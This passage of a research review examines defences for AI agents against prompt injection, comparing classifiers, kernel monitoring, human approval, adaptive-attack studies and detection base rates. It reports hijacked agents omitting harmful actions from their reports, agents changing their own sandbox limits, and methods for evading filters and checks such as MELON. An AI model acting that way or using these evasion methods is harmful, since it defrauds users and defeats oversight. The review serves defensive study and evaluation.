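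Auto mode has improved since the original version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, such as whether the code was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

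Supporters of automatic blocking also argue that the realistic alternative is review by a distracted person. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own work might do better.

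Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

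### ARGUS

A single shell command can start several other programs, and checking the command may not reveal everything they do. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, which monitors the agent from the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network, so ARGUS can observe these actions whatever tool or wording led to them. Developers don't have to change the agent to use it.

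Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains an instruction to upload the programmer's cloud password to an outside address. ARGUS first determines what the programmer wants. It accepts text as part of the task only if the text arrived through a channel reserved for the user, such as the keyboard, so nothing in the file can become part of the task. A language model then lists the files and internet addresses named in the request and what the agent may do with each one. Ordinary software removes any permission to change or delete a file that has no basis in the programmer's words.

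ARGUS lets the agent read files and work freely in the project folder. It pauses actions that could do harm elsewhere, such as sending data over the network or deleting files that existed before the session. Software checks each paused action against the list of permissions and the company's list of trusted services. If neither covers the action, a second language model judges whether it fits the task, and ARGUS allows it only if the model is at least 70% confident that it does. If no verdict arrives in time, ARGUS blocks the action.

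An attacker might try to send the password out through a trusted service. ARGUS therefore marks any program that reads a password file, along with any program or file that receives data from that program. A marked program needs the second model's approval to send data anywhere, even to a trusted service, unless the address comes from the programmer's request.

When ARGUS blocks the upload, it ends only the program responsible and any programs it started. The agent sees that its command failed and can go back to fixing the test. Kashyap and colleagues call this *contain-and-continue*. After ten such interventions, ARGUS ends the whole session, which limits how often an attacker can retry.

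To test ARGUS, its designers built a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which agents run real commands. They ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The table leaves out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tried to shut ARGUS down, all without success.

| Model | Attack success without ARGUS | Attack success with ARGUS | False positive rate |
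|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

(Kashyap and colleagues give 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with ARGUS, but that figure includes the 15 shutdown scenarios, while their figure without ARGUS does not.)

ARGUS was best at stopping attacks that made the agent run the attacker's commands or leak information from software build logs. It did much worse when the hostile text was in ordinary files, search results or web pages. With every model except Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded, because they used the same kinds of file and network access as legitimate work.

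With ARGUS on, agents finished the user's task in at least 96.8% of attack runs, less than two percentage points below their rates without it. With GLM-5.2, ARGUS raised a false alarm in every harmless web task, yet the agent completed all its tasks in the web attack runs. Contain-and-continue evidently lets agents finish their tasks despite mistaken blocks. But a completed task doesn't mean the attack failed, since GPT-5.1 without ARGUS completed 98.4% of its tasks while almost every attack on it succeeded.

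Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped attacks in 54.8% of scenarios and completed 77.0% of tasks, while ARGUS stopped attacks in 61.1% of scenarios and completed 98.2% of tasks. The agent worked entirely through shell commands, which also suited CaMeL poorly in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

ARGUS currently runs only on Linux and can't connect the actions of separate agents that work together. It would also do little to protect the accounts assistant, because it assesses a network connection by where it leads, and a payment to the attacker goes through the same bank as a payment to the supplier.

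## The case for human approval and restricted use

A bookkeeper who has paid a supplier for years might notice a new account number that ARGUS would miss. Supporters of the fifth view want a person to make that check before the money leaves, and they want companies to keep agents away from most work of this kind for now. They argue that training, access limits and monitoring make a hijacking rarer or less damaging but can't rule it out, so agents should start with jobs where a hijacking would do little harm.

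### Official advice

The most detailed official version of this view is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

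The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions are high-impact, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that a payment needed no approval. The designers should rate each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the case of the accounts assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. This activity triggers no alerts because in the logs it looks like a trusted agent's normal work.

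A strict reading of this advice would stop the accounts assistant from paying invoices. It could match them to purchase orders and prepare the payments, but the bookkeeper would release the money. The agencies recommend widening an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures. A first stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety, though, because it may only mean that nobody attacked. The company would learn more by creating invoices that contain test instructions and checking whether the assistant follows them.

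The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and don't measure how often approval stops an attack. They consider the technology immature and say that, until standards and testing improve, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published a less hopeful view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one programmers found for SQL injection. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting their actions with ordinary software. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

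The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three levels of human involvement. A person can approve actions before they happen, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to run without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight alongside technical controls and naming the people responsible for the agent. It also suggests running early trials in office hours, when more staff can intervene.

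Watching gives much weaker protection than approving when an agent works fast, because only a payment that needs approval waits for the bookkeeper.

The US standards institute NIST, which did not help write the joint guidance, began 2026 by gathering evidence. NIST's *Announcing the “AI Agent Standards Initiative” for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) set out a programme to help people adopt agents with confidence. Captain Compliance, a compliance company, lists two consultations that closed that spring, one on agent security and one on how agents prove their identity and authority. It says technical guidelines will follow. The law firm Pillsbury expects the results could influence what large buyers demand from suppliers, and possibly what regulators expect of banks and similar firms.

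### Why a person should decide

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that software can't replace the user's judgement, because requests leave too much out. An agent asked to "pay this month's invoices" can't infer from that request whether the bookkeeper would accept a new bank account, and a better model can't infer a preference that nobody wrote down. The same attack may also work on a second model that checks the first.

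They also point to industry practice. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That count is already out of date, since Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August. It also isn't strong evidence that approval works. Companies may ask for approval because it is easy to build, or because it makes the user responsible for the outcome.

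The argument about missing information is stronger, but it supports asking the user only when the answer depends on something the user knows.

### What the bookkeeper needs to see

Suppose the assistant has followed the instruction in the invoice, changed the supplier's bank details and tried to pay $5,000 to the new account. If it writes its own approval request, it might ask to pay "Hartwell Paper, $5,000, to the account on file". The request would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had just changed the account on file.

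A more useful request would come from ordinary software that reads the waiting payment and the company's records directly. For this payment, it might look like this:

| Question | What the bookkeeper sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money? | Account ending 4471, held by J. Marsh | The waiting payment and the bank's name check |
| How much? | $5,000, matching the purchase order | The waiting payment and the order system |
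| Where did the bank details come from? | The accounts assistant changed them at 10:42 today, after opening this invoice; earlier payments went to an account ending 9026 | The change history of the supplier records |
| Can the company undo it? | Probably not, once the bank sends the money | The company's payment rules |

The amount looks normal, but the recipient's name and the history of the bank details reveal the attack. The bookkeeper can then call the supplier on a number on file from before the change, since the number on the invoice may be the attacker's. The approval should cover only the account and amount shown, so any later change cancels it.

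It would be even better to require approval before the assistant edits the supplier's record. A company that requires approval only for irreversible actions would miss this edit, because it can be undone. But until someone undoes it, every payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. It is therefore better to require approval for any action with lasting consequences, even if it can be reversed.

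Many current products tell users little about the actions they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

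For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend showing more clearly what an action would do and whether it can be undone. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not only a single action. If the bookkeeper refuses the $5,000 payment, the assistant should not be free to try two payments of $2,500.

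Sometimes the best response to an approval request is to correct the proposed action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a user for a simple confirmation or hand over control so that a person can change the inputs. With control, the bookkeeper could enter the old account number and let the payment go ahead.

### Keeping the agent out of the approval

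The Gray Swan competition showed that hijacked agents often leave the harmful action out of their closing message, and their approval requests could be just as misleading. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An agent that operates the bookkeeper's computer through the screen might even press the approval button itself.

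The approval request should appear somewhere the agent can't read or change, such as the bank's app on the bookkeeper's phone. The software that holds the payment until it is approved must also be out of the agent's reach. Poireault reports Ariel Fogel's warning that manual review and other controls designed for human operators can fail with agents. In some attacks, an agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox.

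A separate device also helps against the thief who signs in with the bookkeeper's password, because the thief would need the phone as well. For large payments, the company could require approval from a second employee.

### How often people approve

Approval protects the company only if people refuse harmful requests, and the available figures are discouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they look harder at a plan than at a single command. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

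Anthropic's study of paid testers is more informative because it measured their responses to dangerous commands. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many. But even early in a session, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the automatic alternative.

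Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that people who review code written by agents gradually approved more of it. Across 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 reviewers, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Most reviews that did not approve the code left comments without a verdict. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

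Some of that trust may be justified because the agents wrote better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't separate justified confidence from habit. They think the drop in comments suggests habit, but reviewers would also comment less on better code.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions as they came up. Letting users choose their own rules is evidently not an easy way to prevent such actions.

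### Asking less often

The usual reply is that companies should treat reviewers' attention as limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems that guard the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five approval requests, and the reviewer reads each of them. The other sends 300, and by the end the reviewer approves a malicious action without reading the request. An attacker could exploit this by making a hijacked agent send dozens of harmless requests before the malicious one, so companies should also treat a sudden run of requests as a warning.

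Asking for approval less often also preserves more of the benefit of automation. Anthropic reports that software teams using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than other teams, though the teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends making mistakes easy to undo, which means fewer actions need approval.

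Human approval can cost more than it saves if reviewers miss most of the fraud. In the earlier invoice example, 10 of 10,000 invoices are hostile, each fraudulent payment costs $5,000 and each check costs $5, so checking every payment costs $50,000. If a tired bookkeeper refuses 5% of the fraudulent payments, the checks save an average of $2,500.

Suppose the company asks the bookkeeper to approve only payments to new or changed bank details. There are 200 of these, including all ten fraudulent ones, and checking them costs $1,000. If the bookkeeper does as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the checks save the company about $8,500. They are clearly worth doing, but more than eight of the ten fraudulent payments still go through. A bookkeeper who caught nine of the ten would save the company $45,000.

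Reducing the number of requests makes human approval practical, but most of the protection has to come from better requests. A bookkeeper who sees that the bank details changed minutes ago, and who has to ring the supplier before approving, may judge a request far better than a tester glancing at a command. Neither Anthropic nor Yu and colleagues tested this kind of request.

Something also has to select those 200 payments for approval. A hijacked agent can leave out the payments an attacker tricked it into making, and a separate model will sometimes miss one. A fixed rule in code is more dependable, because software can compare an account number with past payments without interpreting the invoice. Human approval therefore works best when added to the access limits that supporters of the second view favour.

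The company can remove any power the accounts assistant doesn't need, such as editing supplier records, so that nobody has to approve requests to use it. The assistant does need to pay new accounts, but it did so on only seven of the 62 days in its baseline, so the bookkeeper has time to ring each supplier.

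## Whether protections survive attackers who adapt

A fraudster whose first hostile invoice fails to fool an AI agent can rewrite it and send another. People who trust trained models and people who prefer to restrict them disagree mainly about whether repeated attempts will eventually succeed. If a persistent attacker can always find wording that works, training only delays the fraud, and rules outside the model have to stop it. But if attackers who study those rules can get around them too, companies that restrict their agents lose useful work in exchange for temporary protection.

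### Twelve defences retested

The strongest evidence against relying on the model came in October 2025 from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

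Every attack repeated the same cycle: try some hostile text, score the result, and use the best attempts to write the next ones. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- *Gradient* methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. They need access to those numbers and are still unreliable, so the team used them against only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores.
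- *Search* relies on a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite earlier attempts, while a second model scores them from 1 to 10.
- *Human attackers*, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, so the results don't rank the defences against each other.

Changing the prompt's wording gave almost no protection against attackers who adapt. *Spotlighting* uses markers to help the model tell outside material from the user's request, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the request after the material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The 1% result came from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting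 barely helped even against the fixed attacks. A third method adds an optimised passage to the prompt to stop users from extracting forbidden material, and attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

Defences based on training did no better. StruQ failed in every test, as did Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist users who want harmful content. The search attack raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from the reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues blame the use of fixed or weak attacks in training. They point out that in image recognition, only training against attacks that improve alongside the model has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's GPT-Red works on that principle, so these failures don't show that newer training fails too.

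Filters scan text for signs of an attack. Three of the four filters tested (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) let through about 90% or more of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The last two defences rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. Attackers got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. On one model, 76% of attacks succeeded against MELON even when the attacker knew nothing about it. An attacker who had MELON's paper and code succeeded 95% of the time, using injections that took effect only in the run that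 included the user's request.

The table covers the defences the team added to two general-purpose models on AgentDojo. The search attack had up to 800 tries at each of about 80 scenarios. The rates are the share of scenarios in which it succeeded, and the median includes only those scenarios.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median tries to first success | GPT-5 Mini, search |
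|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. A perfect score on a static benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt. GPT-5 Mini was still harder to break than Gemini, and Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped it, although results varied a lot between runs of the search.

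People were better attackers than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Among the contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, all of which leave the decision to a model. They did not test CaMeL or similar systems, because in most of the study's scenarios the planner in such systems never reads the hostile text, so the attack was bound to fail. The study is strong evidence against the defences it covers, but it doesn't show how well rules outside the model would work against an attacker who targeted them.

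### How many tries a real attacker gets

Supporters of training reply that these attackers had unusual advantages. The search attack received the agent's output after each try and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. By contrast, someone who emails a hostile invoice to a company learns only whether the money arrives. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated injection attacks, gives its attacker many attempts and full knowledge of the user's task, and acknowledges that this favours the attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests favour the attacker too.

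A simple model shows how much the risk of being caught could matter. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. If these stay the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of success before capture is:

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If each attempt has a success rate *s* of 1%, an attacker who never gets caught will eventually succeed. If the company catches 1% of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 50%, and if it catches 10%, to 9%. With that 10% catch rate, training that cuts *s* to 0.1% would reduce the attacker's chance to about 1%. If nobody looks into failed attacks, the same training only delays the attacker's success. The reply about attempts is therefore strongest for companies that also monitor their agents.

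But attackers can practise unobserved, because anyone can rent the same model, build a similar accounts assistant and test invoices on it before sending one to a real company. The copy won't match the company's set-up exactly, but attacks developed on it may still work. Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-5 rewrite the software around an agent, also developed 82 attacks, each against one version of that software. When they replayed the attacks against four other versions, 43 worked on all four. Practising on a different model helps less. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes significant barriers to transferring attacks between open-source and frontier models.

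Attackers can also succeed with less feedback than the critics of these tests suggest. *CoER* (2026) measured the effect of feedback by giving an attacking model up to three tries at each task against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The attacker succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could learn from earlier tries and in 29.6%, about three quarters as many, when it could not.

Nasr and colleagues defend their generous assumptions about the attacker as normal practice in computer security, where researchers assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They studied whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. If a cluster of ordinary processors can beat a defence in a day, they argue, the defence shouldn't count as secure just because it seems hard to break. Their attacks often took little effort anyway. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without added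 defences, the attacks succeeded in half the scenarios within 13 tries.

### A test with less help for the attacker

*AutoDojo* models an attacker closer to a real fraudster. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user asked for, and learns only how many times each injection succeeded. They argue that a real attacker could learn this, since someone who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive. Over six rounds, the attacker uses a language model to analyse the results so far, suggest why some attempts worked, and write a new injection.

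They tested ten defences on five models, using 389 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter is a trained model that removes injected instructions from text. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Fixed attack success rate | Adaptive attack success rate |
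|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

(The adaptive rate can be lower than the fixed one because the test counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.)

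The filters failed again, though less completely than in 2025. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has altered. PIGuard removed the fixed attack's instructions. The adaptive attack presented the attacker's account as ordinary payment details, so PIGuard found nothing to remove and the agent paid the attacker. A rule that traces the account number to its source would catch this attack.

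The filters did worst when the user left the most decisions to the agent. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks on tasks such as "do everything on my to-do list", but 17.3% when the request spelled out the action and its details. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any kind of task. The to-do-list group had only 24 cases, so the 54.2% figure is uncertain, but most filters showed the same pattern.

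This is the best available evidence that rules hold up better than filters, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the researchers also built ROPE, which performed well. Second, to save money, they developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a cheaper model inside the defence than the one in the final test. Attacks developed against the final configuration might have succeeded more often. Even so, adaptive attacks had a higher success rate against Progent on three of the five models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.6%.

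The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 weaken the case for added defences. Without them, the model completed 70.2% of its tasks and only 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Adding CaMeL reduced attack success to 0.5% but also reduced task completion to 40.4%. Progent reduced attack success to the same level and kept task completion at 63.2%. Either system reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to two. Whether that justifies completing fewer tasks depends on how much damage one successful attack could do, and on whether stronger attackers would succeed many more than seven times against the model without added defences.

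### Abler models as attackers

Better models could help both attackers and defenders. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They organised 16 AI agents into eight teams, which worked in parallel on the same target, compared results and left each other notes. Together the agents had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios.

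The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that records the reading might still refuse to pay a stranger, so these rates may overstate the risk to the accounts assistant. But attackers can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

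The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded. Attackers had up to 150 tries in the first four columns of results and all 320 in the last. Protections outside the Gemini models were off.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
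| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far both the strongest attacker and the hardest target. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the success rates from the oldest model to the newest were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%, so defence has not been falling behind attack within this family. The danger is greater for a company whose agent runs on an older or cheaper model than the attacker's. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, an attacker who switched from 3.8 Flash to Argon would raise the success rate from 27% to 66%.

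The three open-weight models had almost no resistance, despite scoring well on ordinary tests of ability. This supports the Gray Swan competition's earlier finding that a model's training matters more than its general ability.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at injection, but their evidence comes mostly from Argon. Of the five attackers they compared, Argon had the highest score on a separate hacking test (87%) and was the most successful at injection. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the hacking test, more than twice Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, yet when these two models attacked Argon, each succeeded in at most a few per cent of scenarios.

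Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one without a list of methods that had worked before, and in 95% when it could build up such a list across scenarios. Criminals who pool what they learn from many victims might see a similar benefit.

There are also signs of progress. The team ran a variant of its attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's usual protections on, and broke six within 25 tries. A year earlier, the search attack had broken at least half of a similar set on Gemini 2.5 Pro within 13 tries. The attackers and protections were different, so the comparison is imprecise, but a gap this large probably reflects real improvement. Kurakin and colleagues still conclude that developers should not rely on training alone. Opus 5 lost most of its resistance when Gray Swan improved its automated attacker, which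 suggests the same.

### The retest of Progent

If rules written in ordinary code are harder to beat than trained models, an adaptive attack on a system that uses such rules should gain much less than the attacks of 2025 did. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments.

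The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, the language model that updates the permissions. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, in line with the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers had found in their own adaptive tests.

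The result fits the claim that rules are harder to beat, but it is weak evidence. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand as a single template and did not revise it when it failed. They suspect that making the text sound routine also made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low number could be due to a poor attack rather than a good defence.

The averages are also based on few attacks. No attack worked in the office environment even without Progent, so only the other two environments tested the defence. They had about 112 combinations of task and attack. The published rates imply that about six of these succeeded per run with the standard attack and about four with the adaptive one. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often (3.7%, compared with 1.9%), but the difference is within the normal variation between runs.

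Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models against injections, also shows why a failed attack is hard to interpret. An automated attacker earned no reward against most of the models tested, so it couldn't tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper treats this as a test that didn't work, and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

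### Attacking the rules

An attacker who understands the rules can also look for harm that those rules allow, such as an inflated amount on an invoice. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, and they name these as the next thing to study.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives an example from agents that operate a computer through the screen. As in CaMeL, the planner fixes the plan in advance, but the plan has branches, and the agent follows one based on a second model's description of the screen. Deceptive page content can make that description false and send the agent down the branch the attacker wants. In one test, a deceptive advertisement led the agent to a site the attacker controlled, even though the page's underlying code was available as a check.

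The protection also depends on the policies a company writes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, and every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. In two other cases, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, so hostile text in the file could control the agent without ever reaching the planner.

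### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would pit trained models and rules against the same attackers. Narisetty and colleagues propose part of such a test, with an attacker who knows the policy and can keep revising the wording. The attacker can also try to disguise where data came from, trick people into giving approval or extract information indirectly. Testers would record how many attacks succeed, how much legitimate work the agent completes and how often it asks for approval.

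To compare the two views directly, researchers could build four versions of the accounts assistant: an ordinary model, a well-trained model, an ordinary model with rules, and a well-trained model with rules. Skilled people and a swarm like Google DeepMind's would attack all four with the same number of tries. The test would need some safeguards of its own:

1. The attackers must first beat the unprotected version most of the time. Otherwise, failure against the others would mean little.
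2. Harm through permitted actions must count, including inflated amounts and false reports to the bookkeeper.
3. The tasks must include some that require the agent to change its plan, so that a system can't win by refusing to do the work.
4. The rules must run in their original form. The adapted versions that Nguyen and colleagues tested left it unclear whether the approach or the adaptation had failed.

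The most informative result would be how the attackers' success rate changes between the first try and the thousandth. If it climbs against the well-trained model but stays flat against the ordinary model with rules, companies should put most of their effort into rules. If it stays just as low against the well-trained model, and that model completes more work, the case for heavy restrictions weakens. If attackers succeed mainly through actions the rules allow, ordinary fraud controls may matter more than better wording in training or tighter checks on tool calls.

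## Whether monitoring can find hijacked agents without too many false alarms

Monitoring makes repeated attacks risky for the attacker, because every failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice. But the software also has to avoid flagging harmless sessions, which vastly outnumber hijacked ones. Supporters of behaviour analytics think it can do this well enough to be useful, while critics expect security teams to miss the few real alarms among thousands of false ones.

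### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions and attackers hijack ten of them. The company has a detector that catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Let *h* be the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(hijacked | alarm) = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

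The top of the fraction is the share of all sessions that are both hijacked and flagged, and the bottom is the share flagged for any reason. With *h* = 0.00001, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, about 0.095% of alarms are real. In a million sessions, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so an analyst has to work through more than 1,000 alarms on average to find each hijacking.

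Catching more attacks hardly helps, because even catching all ten would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, *hd* has to equal (1 − *h*)*f*, which means a false positive rate of about 0.001%, or one in 105,000 harmless sessions. The false positive rate of the detector in the example is about a thousand times higher.

The target is even harder to reach for software that judges each tool call separately. In a session with 30 calls, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of calls will flag about a quarter of harmless sessions, if its mistakes are independent. To flag only one harmless session in 105,000, it could wrongly flag only about one call in three million.

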